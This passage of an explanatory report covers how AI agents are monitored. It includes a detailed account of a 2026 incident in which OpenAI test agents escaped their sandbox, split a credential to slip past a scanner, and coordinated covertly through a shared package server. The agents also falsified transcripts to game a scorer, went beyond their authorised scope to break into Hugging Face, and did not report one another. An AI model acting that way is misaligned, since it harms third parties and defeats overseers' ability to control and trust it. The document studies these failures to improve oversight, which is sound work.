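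Adding records can also make a detector perform worse. The best result on unfamiliar attacks, 0.922, came from a small language model that read only kernel records. The test somewhat overstates every detector's performance, because a planted attack counted as malicious only if the captured records showed its effect. Undetected attacks that left no sign in either record didn't count as misses.

Results from ordinary software are similar. *Autoregressive Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models for Microservice Systems* (2026) checked metrics, logs and traces separately and raised an alert if any looked abnormal. Removing one kind of record made detection worse, and removing two made it worse still. Losing the metrics hurt most, probably in part because many of the planted faults, such as processor overload and network delay, affect metrics directly. An agent paying the wrong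 person would not affect them in that way. In the comparisons of monitors with and without the chain of thought, more evidence also mostly helped, though GPT-6 Astra was a partial exception.

### Single steps and whole runs

Adding layers doesn't help much if every monitor looks at one step at a time. Existing guard models typically do this, according to *PASTABench* (2026). *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) makes a related criticism of monitors that read only a short window, because they don't track whether the run still serves the user's task.

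OpenAI described this problem in July 2026, after limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the public project it was working on asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on GitHub.

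The same model split a credential to get past a scanner, and it had openly written in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that this was its aim. A monitor that connected the earlier block, the stated plan and the later steps would have had strong evidence.

OpenAI paused access to the model and rebuilt its safeguards. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and made the sessions easier for users to inspect. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run, looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary, and can pause the run. After a false alarm, the user can let the work continue.

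Rereading a whole run at every check uses many tokens. If each step adds 500 tokens, a monitor that checks after every step reads about 63 million tokens over 500 steps. One that checks every 25 steps reads 2.6 million, but the agent can then take up to 25 steps before anyone notices a problem. Simple checks can reduce token use. The system in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* turns the run into a graph of actions, uses fixed rules to check for drift before each new action, and calls a model for advice only when it detects drift.

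Small error rates per step also add up over long runs. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule, independently of the others, 39% of 500-step runs will contain at least one violation. A monitor that wrongly flags one step in 1,000 would likewise interrupt 39% of clean runs of that length. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends reporting both the violations per step and the share of runs with any violation, because long runs can look safe on average and still contain rare, disastrous sequences.

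The new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions in the replay test, but this result is hard to interpret. OpenAI does not report the detection rates, the number of runs or the false-alarm rate, and it notes that the model might not repeat its earlier behaviour in every replay.

One of the misses that OpenAI rated as minor was a command to shut down every process on its machine that the model was allowed to stop. It did no damage only because it timed out. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI says it has been reducing unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. Nobody outside the company can check that without miss and false-alarm rates from before and after the changes.

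## The Hugging Face incident as seen by each layer

Outsiders can check much more about another failure at OpenAI that month. In July 2026, agents that the company was testing broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Records existed in some form for all five layers, and each layer's records contained signs of trouble before the break-in.

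The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specific flaw to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Their environments shared a package server meant for installing software, and the agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

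Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents for Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files through the server, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

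Most of the attackers mainly hoped to learn from Hugging Face's systems how an automated scorer worked, rather than to find answers. Agents had already worked out how to compute the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating.

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and could redact non-public information. Their scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. There is therefore independent evidence of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of what its staff saw and did.

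### Signals and responses from May to July

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports none |
| June 27 | A security tool detects a port sweep, a systematic search for services that answer on a network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
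| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity makes the package server fail, and an alert follows | Responders find that agents had administrator access, take the server offline and rebuild it |
| July 7 | None | OpenAI resumes security tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | OpenAI reports none |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shuts them out on July 13 |
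| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | The security tool detects unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym |

The alert of July 19 concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI reports no alert about the Hugging Face break-in while it was happening, and it discovered its agents' role nine days after they first extracted data. Forlini concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

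### Tool calls

The agents' transcripts contained their commands and the results, so OpenAI had a detailed record of the attack, but it doesn't mention anyone reading them during the tests. Staff relied on the security tool, which watches network and account activity. Its alerts of June 27 and July 19 were correct, and neither depended on anything the agents wrote. But OpenAI reports no alert from the tool between July 8 and July 18. One reason may be that installing software from the package server was a normal part of the tests, so traffic to it looked less suspicious.

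Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had deliberately falsified part of the record of their tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely showed any interest in deceiving people. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

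OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to conflict with the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's claim could still be true if its monitors read a different log, or if it means only that agents never changed an entry after the software had stored it. Wijk and colleagues found no successful change of that kind either. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report explains the apparent conflict.

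A tamper-resistant log might not have helped, because it can preserve a false result. Comparing layers was more useful, because other parts of the agents' transcripts show them preparing for the alterations, and they discussed their plans openly in their reasoning.

The transcripts also lacked a timestamp for each action, which any ordinary trace would contain. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In a check against known times, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off, and an error of hours could reverse the order of two discoveries.

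### Chain of thought

The agents' reasoning was the most explicit record of the incident. On finding the message board, one agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Another noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An agent that recognized the attack as out of scope gave its reason for taking part anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

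No agent reported the others. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person. OpenAI would have needed a monitor to read the agents' reasoning, but its monitoring at the time focused on internal coding work rather than research tests.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The timing is plausible, because agents started the main message board on the evening of July 8 and first extracted data from Hugging Face more than two days later, early on July 11. Fifty-three agents posted on the board in its first three hours. If a monitor missed 90% of such agents and its misses were independent, it would have only a 0.4% chance of missing all 53. In practice its misses would be somewhat correlated, but it would still have had many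 chances to catch one.

It's unclear how many other alerts the monitor would have raised that week. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and it found that cheating during training was common and mostly involved looking up answers on public websites or in version histories. A useful monitor has to page staff about the message board without also paging them about every agent that searches for an answer. OpenAI doesn't report a false-alarm rate or say how it tested the claim, and Wijk and colleagues didn't check it. OpenAI had also studied this incident closely before making the claim, and a monitor adjusted after an incident should do well on it.

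The result may also depend on agents not expecting anyone to read their reasoning. One agent that was considering tampering with its transcript wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues looked for agents manipulating their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found no evidence. They suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. An agent that expected a monitor might write less openly, and GPT-6 Astra already writes shorter chains of thought than its predecessor, so the result may not apply to agents later than July's.

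### Shared storage as memory

On May 12, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. The notes were in effect memory writes, though OpenAI hadn't intended the server to be a memory for agents.

When OpenAI rebuilt the server on July 6, it erased the notes, but the agents could still use what they had learned in training. The research model had trained while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Two days after the rebuild, agents running this model started a new board, using folder names as messages. A log of the server's contents couldn't have recorded this habit, because it was stored in the model itself.

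The agents also passed their work from run to run. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent then coordinated much of the cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with it.

On July 19, after the attack, agents running a different internal model found secret keys in old entries that earlier agents had left on the server. They used the keys to regain administrator access. The July 19 transcripts show where these agents found the keys, but a reader would need the earlier runs to learn how the keys got there.

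Nothing on the board proved who had written a message, so Wijk and colleagues had to search the transcripts afterwards to establish authorship. In a random sample of 100 messages, their AI analysts traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them, identified a likely author for six more, and could not identify one for the last. Software that recorded each entry's author at the time of writing would have made the search unnecessary. The agents also had trouble verifying authorship. On July 13, one accidentally posted under another's name. Nineteen of them then published cryptographic keys, and they signed 429 messages that day.

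### Guardrails

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran the tests without most of its guardrails and relied on isolation. It left out the classifiers that block dangerous hacking work by customers' agents, the instructions that tell those agents to stay within bounds, and Auto-review, which Codex users can turn on. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet, and the agent then got around them through the package server. OpenAI doesn't say whether the blocked attempt raised an alert.

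OpenAI argues that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe.

| Guardrail | OpenAI's finding | Why the evidence is limited |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers | They would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers | The assigned work was also hacking |
| Production instructions and software | Attempts to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold | Preliminary experiments, with no number of runs |
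| Auto-review | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked | Preliminary experiments, with no number of runs or false-alarm rate |

The claim about classifiers is probably true but doesn't help much. If the classifiers flag hacking in general, they flag the assigned task as well as the attack on Hugging Face, so turning them on would have prevented the attack by preventing the test. Wijk and colleagues also think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions, but assessing this was outside their scope.

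The hundredfold drop would be impressive if it held up, but even a few remaining attempts could matter, because one agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and hundreds of others later joined the attack. OpenAI credits the drop to ChatGPT's production setup in one passage and to Codex's in another, so it's unclear which setup it tested.

Auto-review is more relevant because it can, in principle, distinguish an attack on the assigned target from one on an outside company. However, running it on an old transcript can show whether it would have flagged an action but not what the agent would have tried next, which matters because these agents rarely gave up.

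When there are more agents, a monitor is more likely to catch at least one and alert staff, but a guardrail is less likely to stop every agent that could share a way in with the others. If 53 agents each attempted a dangerous action once and a guardrail independently stopped 90% of attempts, it would have a 0.4% chance of stopping them all. Auto-review would therefore have been more useful if its refusals had also alerted staff, who could then have stopped the whole test.

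### Performance

Of the signals before the breach, only the July 4 outage led OpenAI to take strong action. Agents had made so many requests that the package server failed, and the responders who came to repair it found the intrusion. The availability alert wasn't designed to catch misconduct. If the agents had made fewer requests, the server might have stayed up and nobody would have looked.

The rebuilt server might have given a similar warning. By July 20, one area of it contained about 20 million files and folders, of which roughly 1.2 million were messages or pieces of shared files. Wijk and colleagues sampled the rest with an AI analyst and judged that over 90% were related to cheating, while less than 5% looked like the result of ordinary software installation. Counting new files and folders per hour could have revealed the surge, although OpenAI doesn't say how many were added in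 a normal week.

OpenAI also found that an agent's chance of joining the message board could rise with the difficulty of its task and the number of reasoning tokens it used. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved, which made up only 22% of the test. The test was designed to let agents keep trying, so long runs were normal and an alert based on token use alone would have raised many false alarms. Staff could still have used token counts to decide which transcripts to read first.

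The test's success rate could have misled someone who watched only that number into seeing a breakthrough in hacking ability. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the joint report, agents took four hours to develop a cheat that worked on any task. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the computed flags and received perfect scores. Success on a task that no model had ever solved should have been a reason to read the transcript.

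Performance records don't explain how the attack ended, either. Early on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including all the ones that the investigators' AI analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down, but they don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### How far to trust the AI analysts

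The 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read in full. Many contained millions of tokens, and if the average was 2 million, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free credits, and then checked samples by hand.

These AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Their first search for deception didn't find the altered tool calls. A later search found 96 altered transcripts but missed others that the investigators knew about, so 96 is a minimum.

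The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description. The analyst that wrote up the case didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analyst to review the write-up, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the monitor and some of the agents it studied could share blind spots. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

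Their figures are therefore not equally reliable. The investigators used fixed text patterns to count the messages and a simple text search to find most of the 1,200 agents. The figures for attackers (700) and altered transcripts (7%) come from GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments. The findings about motives are even less reliable. An AI analyst reported that 97 of 100 agents joined the attack at least partly to get at the scorer, but the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail.

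The choice of transcripts also affected how much of the incident was visible. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for known signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A broader search for any agent that had used the message board later raised the share to just over 90%. A monitor that looks only for known signs of an attack could likewise miss most of the activity.

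### A missing layer or alerts that nobody acted on

Whether OpenAI lacked a layer of monitoring or failed to act on the alerts it had depends partly on the dates. From July 8 to July 18, it had no monitor that could show staff what was happening. Nobody was reading the agents' reasoning or monitoring the package server as a form of memory, and most guardrails were off. A chain-of-thought monitor could well have made a difference during that period.

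Staff had the most important facts before that. In May, a team had seen agents using a message board. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, responders traced suspicious activity to the right test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route through the network. On-call staff still decided the test could continue. When OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had found it nine days earlier.

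The July 5 response was fast but addressed only part of the problem. Staff removed the agents' access and blocked the flaw they had used, then resumed testing two days later. The agents soon found a different flaw. OpenAI had treated the outage as a software security incident, but it was also evidence that the agents would break rules and work together to finish their tasks.

In fairness to the on-call staff, a port sweep isn't surprising in a hacking test, and OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless alerts they had to handle. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the July attack, since the attack came from new runs that used a different flaw. Stopping the test would have helped only if staff had also changed it before restarting.

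Even so, the alerts that no one acted on explain more of the failure than the missing monitor does. In July, a chain-of-thought monitor would have shown staff that agents were coordinating through the package server, but responders had already discovered this in June. The monitor might have made the danger clearer, because the agents openly wrote that they were going beyond their instructions, but someone would still have had to stop the test.

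OpenAI's commitments of August 26 address both problems.

| Commitment | Status in the report | Earlier weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the chain of thought wherever a model has tools | Expanded to training and tests of frontier models; full coverage is a goal | Nobody read the reasoning in July |
| Notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding, and page them at any hour about the most severe | System in use; 30 minutes is a goal | Staff learned of the breach days later |
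| Pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Expected of the teams that receive a page | The test continued after June 27 |
| Stop tests automatically if nobody answers a page | In development | Stopping depended on staff |
| Halt all tests of one type with a single tool | In development | Stopping ExploitGym took until July 20 |
| Define which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a test | In development | Leaders didn't know about the message board |

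The rule on pausing is the most important change because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. Under that rule, the June 27 alert would have stopped the test if it had led to a page, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real. Speed also matters, because in the five and a half hours between the July 19 alert and the first steps to stop the tests, agents took control of more machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert.

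The 30-minute limit will work only if staff can investigate each page that quickly, and OpenAI doesn't say how many pages they receive.

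## Alerts, human review and how long records are kept

The number of alerts staff receive depends on how much a company records, how much of that its monitors check and how often they raise false alarms. Some engineers want to keep full records of every run, while others want to keep less because records cost money, expose customers' data and take up reviewers' time.

Those who want full records point out that nobody knows in advance which details an investigator will need. Wang, Sun and colleagues warn that later analysis cannot faithfully recover what the software leaves out during a run. OpenAI, for instance, could not reconstruct the timestamps missing from the July transcripts.

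OpenAI's review after the attack is good evidence for this side. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of earlier training and test runs. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, and copied the original. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent used its browser's administrator rights to take over the machine and change the time. Training had rewarded both runs, so a log of results alone would have listed them as successes. The old runs also showed that cheating and this kind of probing had increased during training.

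But OpenAI made this search after the attack, when it knew what to look for. The saved runs helped explain the attack, but they could have helped prevent it only if someone had read them in time.

Reading records usually costs far more than storing them. Suppose a company has a million runs a day, each as long as the 6,200-token refund. At about four bytes per token, that is 25 gigabytes a day. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing a full year of runs would cost about 180 dollars a month. Having a model read every run once, at 1 dollar per million tokens, would cost 6,200 dollars a day. Closer monitoring can cost even more. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new token-level monitoring, now required for its most capable training runs, at roughly 20% of computing power.

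### A hundred harmful calls in a million

Reviewers' time is limited, and because harmful actions are rare, most of it can go to false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 1,000,000 tool calls in a month and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that misses 10% of the harmful calls catches 90. If it also flags 0.5% of the harmless calls, it raises about 5,000 false alarms. Reviewers then receive about 5,090 alerts, of which fewer than 2% are real.

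In general, if π is the share of calls that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f)

With these numbers, 1.8% of alerts are real. A monitor that missed nothing would raise that share only to 2.0%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 3.5%. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 11,000.

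Reviewing 5,090 alerts at five minutes each would take 424 hours, more than two full-time jobs. Reviewers would spend over 98% of that time on harmless calls, and they might become much less careful, as Claude Code's testers did after 50 permission prompts. The company can save some time by grouping alerts from the same run, so that one person reads the run once.

Real systems can raise far fewer alerts than this. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 runs triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the highest level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. It averages about seven alerts a day, which is few enough for people to read.

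A low number of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and both they and the monitor could miss a well-hidden problem.

### Tiered review

Companies can reduce false alarms by reviewing in tiers. A cheap monitor checks every call, a stronger one checks the calls it flags, and a person reviews those the stronger monitor still flags. In the example, the stronger monitor checks only 5,090 of a million calls, so it could cost almost 200 times as much per call as the cheap monitor without costing more in total.

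Suppose the stronger monitor misses 10% of the harmful calls it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It then passes on 81 harmful calls and 100 harmless ones, so staff get 181 alerts instead of 5,090. Nearly half of these alerts are real, and staff can read them all in about 15 hours.

The lower workload comes with more misses. The stronger monitor can't recover the 10 harmful calls that the weaker one let through, and it misses another 9. If the reviewers also miss 10% of the remaining 81, the system stops or reports about 73 of the original 100.

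The company could make the cheap monitor more sensitive. It would then miss only 2% of harmful calls but flag 5% of harmless ones. The table compares the options.

| Arrangement | Harmful calls that reach a person | Harmless calls that reach a person | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap monitor only | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Cheap, then stronger | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Cheap but more sensitive, then stronger | 88 | 1,000 | 8% |
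| Cheap, then a stronger one that makes similar mistakes | 81 | 1,000 | 7% |

The more sensitive version catches 7 more harmful calls but adds 900 false alerts. The extra alerts would not be worth reviewing for small refunds, but they might be for commands that delete databases.

In the last row, the stronger monitor wrongly flags 20% of the harmless calls it receives instead of 2%. This can easily happen because monitors often make mistakes on the same calls. A company should measure the stronger monitor on calls that the cheap one has flagged, because its error rates on ordinary traffic would make the arrangement look better than it is.

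### Blocking first or reviewing later

A company also has to decide whether the agent must wait for review before it acts. Reviewing actions afterwards causes no delay, but the harm may already have happened. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed actions afterwards, and SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster version could eventually check them before they run.

Automatic checks needn't slow an agent down much. If the faster monitor takes a tenth of a second and the stronger one takes five seconds, the average call waits about an eighth of a second, because only one call in 200 needs both. A human reviewer may take minutes or hours. CNCF's team tracks how long approvals take, since an agent can't continue until someone answers its request.

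False alarms cost more when they block something. If the cheap monitor alone could block calls, it would interrupt about 22% of harmless runs that contain 50 calls each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each correct block prevents. Let c be the cost of a false block and h the harm that a correct block prevents and a later review could not undo. Blocking pays when

90h > 5,000c

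so h has to be at least 56 times c. If a false block costs the refund shop 2 dollars in delay and staff time, blocking is worthwhile only for payments that would lose it more than about 111 dollars. With the stronger monitor in place, the condition becomes 81h > 100c, and the limit falls to about 2.50 dollars.

The formula also explains why engineers usually block irreversible actions and review the rest later. If a coding agent edits a file and the old version still exists, a reviewer can restore it later, so h is small. If an agent sends a customer's address to a stranger, nobody can take it back. The shop could also make some actions reversible, for example by holding each refund for an hour so that a monitor that reads afterwards has time to stop the payment.

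CNCF warns that an agent in a tight loop can spend its budget within seconds, before an alert reaches anyone. The team therefore relies first on fixed limits, such as a maximum number of calls per tool, and uses alerts for problems that develop more slowly.

### Who can stop a run

An alert during a run helps only if someone is allowed to stop the run. The downsides of stopping, such as a lost test or angry customers, are immediate and visible, whereas the harm it would prevent is uncertain. A junior employee who has to justify the interruption may well wait for someone more senior. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

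Suppose the refund shop's monitor sends an alert at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that the agent is paying claims without photos. The night worker sees it, but only the manager can pause payments, and she returns at 9 a.m. on Monday. At 1,000 refunds a month, the agent pays about 76 more refunds in those 55 hours, worth roughly 9,200 dollars. If the night worker could pause payments and the alert was false, about 76 customers would get their money up to two days late.

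IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that companies often point to an organizational chart as proof of human oversight, although a chart doesn't show who would act. It lists what a company should be able to show instead. For the shop, that might look like this:

| Element | Refund shop |
|---|---|
| Named reviewer | Tonight's duty worker, with a named deputy |
| Authority | Can pause all payments without asking anyone |
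| Trigger for stepping in | Three flagged refunds in an hour, or one above 1,000 dollars |
| Escalation route | Phone the manager, then the owner after 15 minutes |
| Record | Who paused or resumed payments, when and why |

Software can pause the agent if nobody answers an alert, as OpenAI plans for its tests. The company using the agent still needs a named person to decide when to resume it, or staff will be tempted to restart it just to clear the backlog.

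Once the relevant rules apply, the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems (companies or authorities that use them in their work) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's page *Article 26* reproduces the part of the Act that sets out these duties.

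### What sampling loses

A company that can't keep or read every record may take a random sample. As with Google's Dapper traces, a sample shows common problems well but can easily miss rare harm.

If the company keeps 1% of its million calls at random, it will keep one of the 100 harmful calls on average, and it has a 37% chance of keeping none. Harmful calls tend to occur in the same runs. If all 100 came from five runs and the company kept a random 1% of whole runs instead, it would have a 95% chance of keeping none of the five.

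Sampling is even worse at catching harm that passes through memory. The false photo rule entered the shop's memory store in run 118 and led to a payment in run 964. With an independent 1% sample of runs, the chance of keeping both runs is one in 10,000.

When harm is this rare, staff also can't reliably estimate a monitor's miss rate by sampling the calls it passed. In the example, about 995,000 calls pass the cheap monitor, including 10 harmful ones. If staff read a random 1% of them, almost 10,000 calls, there is a 90% chance that they find nothing harmful. But finding nothing would also be consistent with about 300 missed calls, far more than the 90 the monitor caught. A better way to measure misses is to plant harmful test cases and count how many the monitor catches.

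The company can improve its odds by using risk to decide what to keep. It might keep every payment, deletion and memory write in full and sample only the searches and look-ups. It can also wait until a run ends, then keep every run with an error, an unusual cost or a guardrail block, plus a random sample of the others. This saves a lot of storage, but the improper 480-dollar refund had none of these signs, so this method would keep its run only if the random sample included it. Wang, Sun and colleagues raise a similar concern about tools that shorten long logs before analysing them. If the tool removes the decisive passage, no later step can recover it.

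### Private data and leaked secrets

Fuller records help investigators, but they also expose more personal data. A customer's prompt may contain her address or card number. The chain of thought can contain guesses about things she never said, such as "she mentions a hospital, so she may be ill". If the agent saves such a guess to memory, it can resurface in later conversations. If the shop deletes the memory but keeps the log entry from when it was saved, the shop still has the guess.

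Logs also collect passwords and access keys, since agents often receive them in tool results. Anyone who can read the log can use them. An intruder could find an ordinary log as useful as OpenAI's agents found the old keys in shared storage on July 19. CNCF adds that staff will search the audit log during every incident review, so more people will see any secrets in it.

Removing secrets before writing a log entry is safer than cleaning the log later, because copies may already exist in backups. Software can recognize card numbers and common types of key by their format, but it will miss a password in an ordinary sentence or a credential that an agent has split in two.

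Removing too much can ruin the evidence. If the shop replaces every customer's name with "removed", an investigator can't see that one person was behind 23 refunds. The shop can instead replace each name with a code computed from the name and a secret key. The same customer then always gets the same code, and only someone with the key can link it to her. A few details in the free text of a complaint may still identify the customer without her name.

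Checking only the agents' replies would miss some leaks, because private data can appear in the messages a group of agents send one another even when their final answer contains none. Wang, Sun and colleagues describe AgentLeak, a study that compares these internal messages with the final output. A system called CapChain checks whether each field in a message is allowed for its purpose, removes fields that aren't and logs the decision. Some of the removed data might never have reached anyone, so the number of removals doesn't measure how much leakage CapChain prevented.

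A company can settle part of the dispute by keeping different records for different periods. The full text has to last at least as long as harm usually takes to surface. If the refund shop checks its refunds against returned goods every quarter, deleting runs after 30 days would leave it unable to explain most of what it finds. A reasonable schedule might be:

| Record | How long the shop keeps it |
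|---|---|
| Full text of ordinary runs | Six months |
| Times, amounts, tool names and guardrail decisions | Two years |
| Full text of disputed or flagged runs | Until the case is closed |
| Original message behind a stored memory | As long as any memory depends on it |
| Passwords and access keys | Never in the log |

The fourth row conflicts with privacy if a customer asks the shop to delete her message. The shop could then delete the memory too, which would also stop the agent from acting on a claim that nobody can check any more.

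### What EU law requires

The AI Act's logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems. These include AI that filters job applications, evaluates students or serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The refund agent would probably not count, but an agent that ranks applicants for a job at the shop would.

Most of the duties in the table fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under their own name. The duties come from the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and from the European Commission's *Article 12*.

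| Duty | Who | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Provider | The system's lifetime |
| Keep the automatic logs under its control | Provider and deployer, each for its own | At least six months |
| Keep technical documentation | Provider | 10 years after the system enters the market or service |
| Give authorities access to logs on a reasoned request | Provider | No separate period |

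The ten-year rule covers documents about the system, such as its design and quality controls, not the logs of individual runs. Those logs must be kept for at least six months. The period has to suit the system's purpose, and other EU or national law can change it. The most important such law is data protection law, which generally requires companies to delete personal data once they no longer need it. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

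The Act doesn't specify which layers to record. The system must log events that help identify risks, monitor the product after release and let deployers monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. A deployer has to keep only the logs under its control, so if it rents a model and never receives the raw chain of thought, it probably has no duty to keep it.

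None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on July 27, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
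| Products under EU safety law, or their safety components | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. Systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless.

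Companies may still need the extra time. IAPP, writing before the postponement, found that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A company can test this by asking an employee to find the full record of one run from five months ago.

The Act also excludes research and testing done before a system is placed on the market or put into service, so its logging duties probably would not have covered the internal research model behind most of OpenAI's July incident.
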